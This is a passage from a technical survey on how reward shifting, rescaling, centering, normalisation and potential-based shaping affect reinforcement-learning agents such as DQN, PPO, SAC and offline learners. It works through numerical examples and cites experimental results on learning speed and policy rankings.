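Tasks with many short time steps tend to have small gaps between action values, because a single action makes little difference. In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) widen these gaps by changing the learning rule instead of the reward. One of their rules, based on Baird's advantage learning, lowers the target for each action by α[V(s) − Q(s, a)], where V(s) is the highest action value in s and α is between 0 and 1. This lowers the target for every action except the one with the highest current value. They prove that at least one optimal action still has the highest value after learning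 if the model can represent the values exactly.

A related, gap-increasing rule was tested on the bicycle task, where each step lasts a hundredth of a second. The model stored values on a coarse grid, with each cell covering more than 200 times the typical change in direction from one step. With the ordinary rule, the early policies circled the goal forever because of the coarse grid, not because of a faulty bonus. With the gap-increasing rule, the bicycle balanced and reached the goal sooner.

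Across 60 Atari games, a neural network trained with the advantage-learning rule scored significantly higher than the standard method, DQN, on 37 and lower on one. In the game where Bellemare and colleagues measured the gaps, the gaps were larger, but the value estimates were also lower and more realistic, so the larger gaps may not explain the whole improvement. The experiments support the view that small gaps are a practical problem for approximate learners, but they don't test potential shaping.

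### Large targets and neural networks

Most neural networks include an intercept in their final layer, so they can represent a constant offset, but training may not store the offset there. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* notes that value networks usually start with outputs near zero, so they have to learn any offset from data.

In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict random numbers from images of handwritten digits, with the same constant added to every number. They then trained the same networks on new random numbers, with either the same constant or none added. The larger the original constant, the worse the networks fitted the new numbers, even when the new numbers included the same constant.

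Lyle and colleagues suggest that the network stores the offset in one direction of its internal features. That direction grows much larger than the others, which makes further training difficult. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it.

The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a second possible mechanism. When a network predicts large targets badly, its large errors produce large gradients, which can make its weights grow quickly.

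This matters in reinforcement learning because the network has to keep learning new targets as the policy improves. Lyle and colleagues began with an earlier result in which a DQN agent had increasing difficulty learning a simple task, where it earned a reward of 1 for naming an image correctly. They argue that the main cause was the rise in the targets' average, not the changing of the targets in itself.

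If they are right, a potential close to the optimal values should help a network stay trainable by keeping the targets near zero, and one that moves the targets far from zero should make the network less trainable. But their offset experiment had no actions, rewards or bootstrapping, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for an agent trained on shaped rewards.

Researchers have since studied other causes of the same problem. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) describes the loss of learning ability as still hard to explain in theory and proposes a method that keeps the network's gradients from becoming too small. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reviews work that links unstable training to changes in the network's internal features during long periods of bootstrapping.

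### Do larger networks remove the effect?

A larger network can represent more potentials, so it should reduce the errors caused by a limited model. If it fits the exact action values under both rewards, the agent makes the same choices under both, apart from ties. But no network can compute a potential that depends on information missing from its inputs. The agent that can't tell A from B would learn the same wrong values with a network of any size.

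A reward transformation can also change how quickly training finds the better action, even when the model can represent the right values. For example, the one-parameter model with the intercept added can fit both rewards exactly. We start it at w = c = 0 and train it by gradient descent on both actions at once, with a step size of 0.1. After one update on the plain rewards of 1 and 2, the learned values are 1.1 and 0.7, so the agent prefers the worse action. It does so for the first 32 updates, because gradient descent first raises both values and only slowly corrects the difference between them. With Φ = 3, the values after one update are −1.3 and −0.8, and the agent prefers the better action from then on. Both runs converge to the right choice, but stopping them after 20 updates would give two different policies.

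The nearest evidence on network size comes from *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023), which measured how much learning ability networks lose during training. Severe losses were easiest to produce in small networks, but even the largest convolutional networks that fit in a single GPU's memory lost some ability when trained on simple image-classification tasks. The paper concludes that this loss is unlikely to be the main limit for a sufficiently large network on a sufficiently simple task, though designers usually can't tell in advance whether their task is simple enough.

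These were classification tasks, so they had no potential function or action values to compare. A direct test would train networks of several sizes on both a plain and a shaped reward, then count how often their chosen actions differ between the two. None of the experiments described here did that, so it is unclear how large a network must be before shaping stops affecting its choices.

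## What happens when all rewards are shifted or rescaled?

If episodes never end, adding the same number b to every reward raises all exact values by b/(1 − γ) and preserves the ranking of policies. But a neural network's value estimates usually start near zero regardless of the rewards, so the shift changes whether they start too high or too low, and by how much.

Sun and colleagues (2022) shift rewards to control exploration in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*. After a positive shift, the network's first outputs are far too low. Training raises the values of actions that appear in the data, so other actions look worse, as with pessimistic starting values in a table. After a negative shift, the first outputs are too high. An action's value drops when the agent tries it, so untried actions look better, as with optimistic starting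 values.

The fixed-offset result for networks implies that a learner with the shifted reward makes the same updates as one that uses the plain reward and adds −b/(1 − γ) to all its outputs. This equivalence doesn't guarantee that untried actions keep their starting values. Sun and colleagues assume that the network's output stays near zero for actions very unlike those in the data. But a network could instead raise all its outputs together, for example through the intercept of its final layer, which would remove the pessimism.

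### Experiments with shifted rewards

Pessimism is most useful in offline learning, where the learner has a fixed set of recorded transitions and can't test its estimates by acting. It may overestimate the value of an action that is missing from the data and settle on that action. Sun and colleagues shifted the rewards in sets of 10,000 transitions from simulated robots and trained two offline algorithms, BCQ and CQL, with ten runs each. BCQ keeps the policy close to the actions in the data, and CQL lowers the values of other actions. Positive shifts improved both algorithms, and negative shifts made both worse. BCQ's returns normally fell late in training, and a positive shift reduced the fall. CQL is already pessimistic, and its results depended more on the size of the shift. A shift of +8 worked in most tasks, but +1 was better in one task with a hopping robot and +50 was better in one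 with a walking robot.

For robots that learn by acting, they used TD3, an actor-critic algorithm. They trained three critics on the same experience with shifts of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and picked one at random for each episode to train the policy. This method beat ordinary TD3 in all five locomotion tasks. It also beat TD3 with three unshifted critics in most of them, so the extra critics alone don't explain the gain.

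The exploration experiments used DQN on Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, and on four mazes. A shift of −0.5 made DQN learn faster. Sun and colleagues also tested random network distillation, which adds a bonus for unfamiliar states. The bonus is always positive and starts near 1 everywhere, and adding it made DQN do worse. After they subtracted 1 or 1.5 from the bonus, DQN did better than with the plain reward. Shifts as large as −10 caused so much exploration that learning slowed.

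Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, applied the idea to an agent that chooses the population size λ of a genetic algorithm at every iteration. The genetic algorithm searches for a hidden string of n bits. The reward is the number of newly correct bits minus the number of candidate strings evaluated. They trained double DQN, a variant of DQN, ten times for each shift. The table gives the average number of evaluations that the best policies from training needed to find the string.

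| Reward or policy | 100 bits | 200 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of +3 | 681 | 1,579 |
| No shift | 644 | 1,409 |
| Shift of −1 | 568 | 1,315 |
| Shift of −3 | 542 | 1,195 |
| Shift of −5 | 552 | 1,134 |
| Policy derived from theory | 583 | 1,233 |
| Near-optimal policy | 531 | 1,122 |

Without a shift, the agents got stuck choosing λ = 1 almost everywhere, and having them act randomly more often barely helped. Because the best shift grew with n, Nguyen and colleagues also tried setting it automatically, to −0.2 times the size of the median reward before training. The automatic shift gave 542 and 1,179 evaluations.

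### When episodes end

In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko object that Sun and colleagues leave out the condition on terminal states. A uniform shift breaks that condition and can change the ranking of policies, so an experiment may measure the effect of a different task instead of different starting values.

The objection does little damage to the negative shifts in the mazes. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. A run of N steps then has a return of γᴺ⁻¹, and a shift of b on every step changes this to

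[1 − bγ/(1 − γ)] · γᴺ⁻¹ + b/(1 − γ).

The new return is a constant plus a multiple of the old one, so the ranking stays the same as long as the factor in square brackets is positive. With γ = 0.99 and b = −0.5, the factor is 50.5. If we ignore time limits, the negative shift therefore preserves the ranking but makes the differences in return between policies about 50 times larger.

If b is above 0.0101, the factor is negative and the ranking reverses, so the best policy never reaches the goal. A bonus that starts near 1 in every state has a similar effect early in training, so DQN's poor results with that bonus are weak evidence about pessimistic starting values.

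The objection matters more for walking robots. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, note that the standard Hopper, Walker and Humanoid tasks reset when the robot is about to fall. With a shift of +8 and γ = 0.99, a robot that falls loses up to 800 in future bonuses. That loss alone could teach it to stay upright and so raise its return under the original reward. The offline results on Hopper and Walker fit this explanation as well as they fit pessimism.

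Sun and colleagues found that in Humanoid, where a good agent earns about 5 per step, subtracting 5 from every reward raised the final return by 60%, while adding 5 lowered it. A change in the ranking of policies is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the negative shift reduces the reward an agent loses by falling. But the shift also moves a good agent's values from around 500 to around 0, which may help the network learn even if exploration doesn't change.

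The cleanest test uses a version of HalfCheetah that rewards the robot only for moving forward far enough. Standard HalfCheetah doesn't end early, so every policy receives the shift the same number of times. Over eight runs, a shift of −0.5 sped up learning and a shift of +0.5 slowed it down, as the account based on starting values predicts.

The objection is strongest for the genetic algorithm, where an episode ends when the algorithm finds the string or reaches a cutoff. A negative shift adds a fixed penalty to every iteration, and a larger population usually needs fewer iterations. For example, an iteration evaluates about 4 candidates with λ = 2 and about 16 with λ = 8. A shift of −3 raises the penalties per iteration from 4 and 16 to 7 and 19, so the larger population's penalty is 2.7 times the smaller one's instead of 4 times. This makes larger populations more attractive even if exploration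 doesn't change. The improvement is real, because the table reports actual evaluations, but more exploration may not be its main cause.

A follow-up, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025), adds to this doubt. It used a new formula for the automatic shift and varied the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the shift reduced the evaluations for 200 bits from 1,409 to 1,145. With γ = 1, the shift increased them slightly, from 1,173 to 1,181, and the shifted agents did worse over the whole of training. So the shift helped only when discounting gave later iterations less weight.

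When Müller and Kudenko add a constant b to every reward, they preserve the ranking of policies by adding b/(1 − γ) instead of b on the last step. This large final addition can mislead a learner. In one of their grid tasks, every step had a reward of −1 and γ was 0.95. Their shift of +1 cancelled the step penalty and added 20 at the end, including when an episode ran out of time. In some of the five runs, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal, but in others it got stuck returning to a state where an earlier episode had run out of time.

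Wan and colleagues avoid the problem by testing tasks that never end. In their versions of robot tasks and Atari games, a reset is an ordinary transition with a penalty, and the rewards after it still count, so a constant shift preserves the ranking of policies exactly. All five algorithms they tested (DDPG, TD3, SAC, PPO and DQN) performed poorly when the rewards had a shared offset or when γ was close to 1. An offset can therefore harm training even when it doesn't change the ranking.

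### Multiplying every reward by a constant

Positive scaling preserves the ranking whether or not episodes end, but only some learners behave the same under it. Q-learning with a table that starts at zero does. If the rewards are c times as large and the table contains cQ instead of Q, the TD error is

cr + γ maxₐ′ cQ(s′, a′) − cQ(s, a) = c[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The updated table is then also c times the original. Since ε-greedy choices depend only on which value is highest, the two agents act identically. The same is true for a linear model whose weights start at zero.

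Other starting values break this equivalence unless the designer multiplies them by c too. In the three-state example, suppose all values start at 6 and a greedy agent with η = 0.5 tries the direct exit first. The reward of 5 lowers the exit's value to 5.5, so the agent tries B next. If all rewards are ten times as large, the exit's value rises to 28, and the agent takes the direct exit forever.

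A neural network starts from random weights, and its initial outputs don't scale with the rewards. Training can diverge when the target is scaled up, as in the case of a model that outputs θ², starting at θ = 1 with a step size of 0.1. If the target is 2, the output goes from 1 to 1.44, then 1.78, and settles at 2. If the target is 20, the output goes from 1 to 23, then 3.5, then 65, and then diverges.

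Policy-gradient updates are proportional to the returns, so multiplying the rewards by c has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by c, and dividing the learning rate by c reverses it. Sun and colleagues point this out for deterministic policies, and leave reward scaling out of their experiments because they regard it as a question of choosing the learning rate.

Adaptive optimisers such as Adam divide each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which almost completely cancels the factor c. A plain policy-gradient method with Adam therefore hardly changes. A value network is still affected, because its targets are c times as far away while its steps stay the same size. If each step changes an output by 0.01, moving it from 0 to 2 takes 200 steps. With c = 10, the target becomes 20 and reaching it takes 2,000 steps.

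Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each gradient, can also change how much gradients count relative to each other when rewards are rescaled. With a limit of 10, gradients of 0.5 and 5 both pass unchanged. Multiplying the rewards by 100 makes the gradients 50 and 500, and clipping reduces both to 10, so the second no longer counts ten times as much as the first.

Reward clipping has a more serious effect, because scaling can change which policy is best after clipping. In the three-state example, clipping the plain rewards to between −1 and 1 made the direct route best. If the designer first multiplies the rewards by 0.1, clipping changes nothing, and the detour (0.9) remains better than the direct route (0.5). Wan and colleagues note that standard training on Atari replaces each reward with its sign, although researchers evaluate the agents on the original rewards. Using only the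 sign makes scale irrelevant, but it also removes information about how large each reward is.

Henderson and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018) that rescaling rewards changed DDPG's results, with effects that differed between tasks. More recently, Nguyen and colleagues divided the rewards in the genetic-algorithm task by the number of bits, which leaves the ranking of policies exactly the same. The table shows how many evaluations the best policies needed.

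| Algorithm | Bits | Plain reward | Divided by number of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | 100 | 644 | 584 |
| Double DQN | 200 | 1,409 | 1,364 |
| PPO | 100 | 667 | 640 |
| PPO | 200 | 1,561 | 1,481 |

For double DQN with 100 bits, rescaling also raised the share of saved policies that performed about as well as the theory-derived one, from 5% to 29%, but in the final quarter of training the share with the rescaled reward was only 9%. PPO normalised its advantage estimates in these experiments, which removes the scale from the actor's updates, so the scale probably affected PPO mainly through the critic.

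### Temperatures and penalties

An agent using Boltzmann exploration with temperature 1 chooses the higher-valued of two actions with probability 0.73 if their values differ by 1. Multiplying all rewards by 5 raises that probability to 0.993, and multiplying the temperature by 5 as well returns it to 0.73.

For an agent that uses Boltzmann exploration only while learning, scale affects how it learns. In entropy-regularised learning, scale changes the policy that counts as optimal. Algorithms such as SAC maximise the reward plus α times the entropy, which measures how random the agent's choices are. The optimal policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α), where

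Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γα log Σₐ′ exp(Q(s′, a′)/α)].

Multiplying both the rewards and α by c multiplies Q by c and leaves the policy unchanged. Multiplying only the rewards changes the policy, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. This agrees with a result of Skalse and colleagues, who prove that demonstrations from a Boltzmann or maximum-entropy policy determine the reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution. Positive scaling is neither of these, although it preserves the ranking of policies by expected return.

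In the three-state example with α = 1, the entropy-regularised optimum takes the direct exit from A 1.6% of the time and turns back at B 15% of the time, for an expected return of 8.6. Dividing all rewards by ten raises these rates to 16% and 75% and lowers the expected return, measured in the original units, to 5.5. The entropy bonus for choosing between two actions is at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 per step, which is small compared with a reward of 10 but not compared with a reward of 1.

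Rescaling rewards also changes the best policy when there is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. For a single decision with penalty weight β, the best policy chooses action a with probability proportional to π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β), where π_ref is the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy chooses the first of two actions 90% of the time, but the second has a reward that is 1 higher. With β = 1, the best policy chooses the second action 23% of the time. Multiplying the rewards by five raises that to 94%. Adding a constant to all rewards has no effect here, because it multiplies π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) by the same factor for both actions.

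### Centering and normalisation

In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) remove constant offsets in endless tasks by subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from every reward. In one example, an agent cycles through three states and earns 3 on one of the three transitions, so its average reward is 1. The state values are 11.07, 8.97 and 9.96 with γ = 0.9, and 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99 with γ = 0.99. After centering, they are 1.07, −1.03 and −0.04 with γ = 0.9, and 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01 with γ = 0.99. Adding a constant to every reward changes the average by the same constant, so the centered values stay the same.

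An error of k in the estimated average reward shifts all values by k/(1 − γ). Such errors are likely when the learner evaluates one policy using data from another. In a test with seven states, the evaluated policy earned 0.25 per step, but the running average settled near 0.5 because the data came from a policy that earned more. With γ = 0.99, this error shifts every value by 25. Naik and colleagues propose updating the average with the TD error instead of the raw reward. This gives a good approximation if the data include every action the evaluated policy takes.

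Wan and colleagues found that centering improved all five of their algorithms in many tasks, did no harm in the others, and removed the sensitivity to offsets. Performance still declined as γ approached 1, though much less sharply than without centering. Centering doesn't remove differences in scale, and it would cancel a negative shift that a designer had added to encourage exploration. In tasks with episodes, subtracting an average from every reward can change the ranking of policies, as any other uniform shift can.

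Return normalisation corrects for reward scale by dividing rewards by a running estimate of the standard deviation of discounted returns. If two learners have the same experience but one's rewards are c times the other's, their normalised rewards are essentially equal. But if returns become more spread out as the policy improves, the normalised rewards shrink and an entropy bonus with a fixed weight becomes relatively more important. Nguyen and colleagues tried this normalisation in the genetic-algorithm task and saw no noticeable improvement.

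PopArt, which van Hasselt and colleagues introduced in 2016, leaves the rewards unchanged and normalises the value network's targets. It tracks their mean μ and standard deviation σ and trains the network to predict (target − μ)/σ. Whenever μ and σ change, it adjusts the final layer so that the unnormalised predictions stay the same. This handles large offsets and scales without changing the ranking of policies, even when episodes end. It doesn't correct a badly chosen entropy weight or undo reward clipping. It also doesn't make small action gaps easier to learn, because dividing all values by the same σ leaves each gap the same fraction of the whole range.

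## What changes when experience or look-ahead is limited?

S'-redistribution preserves the ranking of policies, but it can make rewards vary so much that a learner needs thousands of times more experience to find the better action. Normalisation can correct the offset and scale of rewards, but it can't remove this noise.

Suppose one action ends the episode in state x or state y with equal probability and gives a reward of 1 either way, while a second action always gives 0. Trying each action once shows which is better. The designer then changes the first action's rewards to 101 for x and −99 for y. Its average reward is still 1, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 100. The average over n tries now has a standard error of 100/√n, so it takes 10,000 tries to reduce the error to 1, the difference between the two actions' average rewards. The better action's observed average still falls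 below 0 about 16% of the time after 10,000 tries, and 46% of the time after 100.

With a fixed step size, the Q-learning estimate never converges, because recent rewards always keep the same weight. At η = 0.1, the estimate fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 23. Reducing this to 1 would require a step size of about 0.0002.

A greedy learner does even worse. Its estimate for the noisy action eventually falls below 0, and from then on it takes the other action, whose value stays at 0. With the original reward and a value table that starts at zero, the same learner settles on the better action. It therefore makes opposite choices under two rewards that rank all policies the same way.

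A learner that averages over known transition probabilities does not have this problem, because ½ × 101 + ½ × (−99) is exactly 1. If the learner knows only the payments and has to estimate the probability p of reaching x, its estimated value is 200p − 99, so an error of 0.005 in p changes the value by 1. Estimating p that precisely again takes 10,000 tries.

S'-redistribution can also reduce noise in the learning target. Suppose an action gives zero reward and leads with equal probability to a state with value 0 or a state with value 20, with γ = 0.9. The target for the action's value is then either 0 or 18. If the designer adds 9 to the reward for reaching the first state and subtracts 9 from the reward for reaching the second, the expected reward doesn't change, but the target is always 9. This requires knowing the transition probabilities and the state values, which the learner is usually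 still trying to learn.

Potential shaping adds the same −Φ(s) to the return of every complete run from state s, so it leaves the noise in those returns unchanged. However, it changes how early the difference between two actions appears in the rewards.

### Showing the best action sooner

In the three-state example, the first plain reward in A points to the wrong action, the direct exit. With the optimal values as the potential, correct actions pay 0 and mistakes pay less, so the learner can find the best action in each state by trying every action once and comparing the rewards. (If transitions are random, it has to average over several tries.)

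Without shaping, one-step Q-learning has to pass information back from later states. On a line of 60 states with a reward only at the far end, each successful run carries the value of the goal back by about one state, so the values in the first state don't change until about the 59th success.

A bad potential can delay learning far more than this. Suppose the goal is five steps along a corridor and gives a reward of 1, and the potential starts at 0, falls by 5 with every step towards the goal, and returns to 0 at the goal. Each step forward except the last then has an immediate penalty of about 5, and each step back earns about 5. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 that has learned to prefer stepping back in all five states moves forward only 5% of the time and needs about 2.9 million steps on average to reach the goal. The plain reward ranks policies the same way, but if action values start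 at zero, all actions are tied under it, and an agent that breaks ties at random reaches the goal after about 30 steps.

The numerical check in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* couldn't detect such a delay because it computed the returns of four policies in a three-state problem directly. The same policy was always best, even with potentials up to 20 times as large as the rewards.

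Learning can be slow even with a perfect potential, because its speed also depends on the starting Q-values. In the 25×25 grid of *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Q-learning converged quickly when these values started at 0, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1.

### How much can learning speed vary?

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, generated about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and lava, where each move slips sideways 20% of the time. About 5,000 of them made the intended policy optimal. Sowerby and colleagues ran Q-learning for 10,000 steps on each of these and found that how often the highest-valued action was the intended one varied widely between rewards.

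To explain differences in learning speed, Sowerby and colleagues define a reward's subjective discount as the smallest discount factor down to which the intended policy stays optimal. It measures how much look-ahead the reward requires. Rewards with a low subjective discount were reliably fast to learn from. Potential shaping with the optimal values lowers the subjective discount to 0, because each correct action then has the highest immediate reward. However, among the rewards they constructed for this purpose, those with an intermediate subjective discount were the fastest to learn from.

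The random rewards share an optimal policy but generally rank the other policies differently. A second experiment, on a line of 60 states with γ = 0.95, comes closer to the subject here. It compared three rewards:

| Reward | At the goal | Elsewhere | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0024 |
| Step penalty | 0 | −1 | 0.0485 |
| Both | 1 | −1 | 0.0509 |

These three rewards rank all policies the same way because each return is a positive multiple of γᴺ plus a constant, where N is the number of steps a run takes to reach the goal. The return is γᴺ under the goal reward, −(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ) = 20γᴺ − 20 under the step penalty, and 21γᴺ − 20 with both. The multiples of γᴺ also explain why the action gaps are in the ratio 1 : 20 : 21.

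Q-learning nevertheless learned faster with either of the rewards that included a step penalty than with the goal reward alone. If the table starts at zero and the agent is ε-greedy, the difference has to come from the constant, which makes the initial zeros optimistic, an effect that Koenig and Simmons analysed. The larger action gaps can't be the reason, because multiplying all rewards by 20 leaves such an agent's actions unchanged.

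Adding more frequent rewards didn't always help. Sowerby and colleagues made every third state a subgoal with a reward of −0.7 instead of −1, and the agent learned more slowly than with the step penalty and goal reward alone. It learned faster when the subgoal rewards increased towards the goal. These changes keep the optimal policy but not necessarily the rest of the ranking.

### Learners that add up whole runs

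Shaping does not change how complete returns from the same state compare, so it can speed up only those learners that rely more on early rewards than on late ones.

This matters for a measure of task difficulty that Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) introduced in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They start from a simple algorithm, GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). From the current state, GORP tries every sequence of k actions m times, each time continuing with random actions until the episode ends. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average return, and repeats the process at the next step.

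With A actions and T steps per episode, GORP uses T²Aᴴ steps of experience in total, where H = k + log_A m. The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues computed complete transition tables for 155 deterministic tasks from Atari games, the Procgen benchmark and MiniGrid. In 104 of them, an agent can act optimally by choosing the action that would be best if all later actions were random. PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 80 of these tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51. The amount of experience PPO needed in the tasks it solved had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the bound based on the effective horizon. For DQN, the correlation was 0.74.

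The reward can affect the effective horizon, as in a task with two actions and ten steps where only one sequence of actions is correct. If the reward is 1 for the complete sequence and 0 otherwise, a random continuation after the correct first action succeeds once in 512 tries on average. GORP then needs to try that action about 355 times for an even chance of seeing a success. If every correct action before the first mistake earns a reward of 1, trying each first action once is enough to identify the correct one.

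An exact order-preserving transformation can't turn the first kind of reward into the second, although Laidlaw and colleagues describe potential shaping as a way to do this. A run with nine correct actions and a mistake at the end earns 0 under the first reward and 9 under the second, while a run that starts with a mistake earns 0 under both. Shaping could add a reward of 1 for each correct action, but the potential has to be 0 at the end of the episode, so a run that fails on the last step would lose all 9.

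Exact shaping changes the total reward of every run from a given state by the same amount, so it never changes GORP's choices, the effective horizon, or whether a task is one of the 104.

Laidlaw and colleagues nevertheless report that the effective horizon helps predict the effect of shaping. They trained PPO and DQN on 77 shaped versions of 33 MiniGrid tasks. The correlation between predicted and actual change in learning time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. Exact shaping leaves the effective horizon unchanged, so the predicted changes must come from something else. The shaped rewards may not have met the condition at the end of episodes, or the changes may come from the bounds used in place of the effective horizon, which is hard to compute directly.

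A rival measure counts how many steps of reward an agent has to consider and ignores all later rewards. Its correlation was 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for DQN. DQN bootstraps from one step to the next, so early in training it responds mostly to nearby rewards, which may be why the measure works better for DQN. All of these tasks are deterministic, so the results provide little evidence about noisy rewards like the one above.

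### Bounds for systematic exploration

Some algorithms don't rely on random actions to explore. They start from an optimistic guess U(s, a) that is at least as high as the optimal value of each action, so untried actions remain attractive until the agent has tested them. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, bound the number of steps on which such an agent's policy is more than ε worse than optimal. For an algorithm called Delayed Q-learning, the bound is, up to logarithmic factors,

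V³ₘₐₓ · Σ max(U(s, a) − V⋆(s), 0) / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁴),

where V⋆(s) is the optimal value of state s, Vₘₐₓ is the highest value that U allows, and the sum runs over all states and actions.

In an example with 1,000 states, four actions per state, γ = 0.99 and an optimal value of 50 in every state, U has to be 100 without prior knowledge, because that is the highest value possible with rewards between 0 and 1. The sum is then 200,000. If U is only 0.5 above V⋆(s) for every action, the sum is 2,000. If U is 0.5 above V⋆(s) for one action in each state and below it for the other three, the sum is 500. These are worst-case bounds, so the improvement in an actual run could be much smaller.

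A potential can supply the optimistic guess. *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov, 2008) adapted shaping to agents that learn a model of the environment. According to *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes and Kudenko, 2009), the 2008 paper showed that R-max keeps its guarantee if Φ(s) is at least the optimal value of s for every state s.

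The original potential in the three-state example fails this condition, so it could keep the agent on the direct exit, as it did with the greedy Q-learner. Grzes and Kudenko compute a high enough potential by solving an easier version of the task, with no walls and with every action having its intended effect.

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, analyse how much an approximate value function Ṽ can help exploration. They assume a finite number of states, episodes of H steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and an optimal value that is never more than βṼ. Their algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, scales the bonus for rarely tried actions by Ṽ instead of by episode length, and caps every learned value at βṼ.

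The cap lets the agent abandon parts of the environment. If an action's value can't exceed 0.6 under the cap, and another action in the same state is worth 0.9, the agent soon stops choosing the first one. It also stops visiting any state that it can reach only through such actions. Up to constants and logarithms, the agent tries an action at most (βṼₘₐₓ/Δ)² times before giving up on it, where Ṽₘₐₓ is the largest estimate and Δ is the gap, here 0.3. With β = 1.5 and Ṽₘₐₓ = 1, this bound is 25 tries, and halving the gap would quadruple it.

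Over T episodes, the main term in the bound on total regret is

H · βṼₘₐₓ · √(N|A|T),

where N is the number of states that the cap doesn't rule out. Ruling out half of the states therefore reduces this term by only 29%. Replacing a second factor of H with βṼₘₐₓ can help much more: with 100 steps per episode and βṼₘₐₓ = 1.5, it makes the term about 67 times smaller.

Simulations by Gupta and colleagues gave different results. They used mazes in which Ṽ was the optimal value function distorted by random factors. Using both changes usually worked best, but the cap alone usually helped more than the scaled bonus alone. The gain was large in a double corridor, where the agent starts in the middle and the cap can rule out one side. It was small in a single corridor, where there is only one way to go. Moderate errors in Ṽ made little difference, but large ones slowed learning.

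UCBVI-Shaped never adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, so these results show how much approximate values help an algorithm built to use them, not how agents behave when trained on equivalent rewards. Gupta and colleagues say that designers rarely use exact potential shaping and mostly rely on hand-made rewards that may change the best policy.

A much tighter limit applies to exact shaping in one setting. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) studies UCRL2, another optimistic algorithm, in endless tasks where the agent maximises its average reward. The bound on its regret depends on how much reward the agent must miss, in the worst case, to get from one state to another. Within a large class of tasks, shaping can raise or lower this quantity by at most a factor of two. The potential that delayed the ε-greedy agent by millions of steps had that effect because the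 agent, unlike UCRL2, explores only by chance.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

An offline learner can't collect more experience to correct its estimates. If it estimates the transition probabilities from its data and then computes the best policy for the estimated environment, it picks the same policy with or without potential shaping, apart from ties. This is because potential shaping preserves the ranking of policies in every environment, including the estimated one.

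S'-redistribution has no such guarantee, because it preserves the ranking only under the true probabilities. Suppose the data contain ten tries of the action whose reward is 101 when it leads to x and −99 when it leads to y. If seven tries led to x, the action's estimated value is 41, and if four did, it is −19. With the plain reward, the estimate is 1 in both cases.

Shaping can still change a learner's choice when an action leads to a state where the data show no actions. Suppose the data for the three-state example show both actions in A but none in B, and the learner gives B a value of 0. With the plain reward, the direct exit is worth 5 and moving to B is worth 0. With the original shaping, the exit is worth 3 and moving to B is worth 3.4, so the learner moves to B. To match the plain learner, the learner with shaping has to give B a value of −Φ(B) = −6.

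Most offline algorithms are pessimistic about actions missing from the data, which is also why shifting all rewards affects them. Li, Misra, Kolobov and Cheng (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that this pessimism can matter more than the reward. On many benchmark datasets, offline algorithms learned good policies even when every reward was replaced with zero or with its negative.

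Their explanation is that a pessimistic learner tries to stay where it has data for as long as possible. If the data come mostly from agents that behaved sensibly, staying close to the data already produces sensible behaviour. They prove that, under certain conditions on the data, every reward in a given class leads to a nearly optimal policy, even if the class doesn't contain the true reward.

The three-state example shows how this can happen. Suppose the data contain only moves from A to B and from B to the exit, and the learner gives every missing action a very low value. The learner then takes the detour whether the rewards are plain, all zero, or negated. If the data contained all four transitions, it would walk between A and B forever under the negated rewards.

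If two equivalent rewards produce the same policy from a fixed dataset, the data may be the reason rather than the equivalence. An experimenter can check by also training on a zero or negated reward. If that produces the same policy, experiments on that dataset can't show whether the learner responds to the ranking of policies.

### Searching a few steps ahead

A planner with a model of the environment can simulate the future, but often only for a fixed number of steps d. Over d steps, the shaping rewards add up to

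γᵈΦ(s_d) − Φ(s₀).

All plans begin in s₀, so the second term doesn't affect the choice between them. The first term gives each plan credit for the state where the search stops. Shaping therefore has the same effect as a leaf evaluation, the estimate a chess program gives to the positions at the end of its search.

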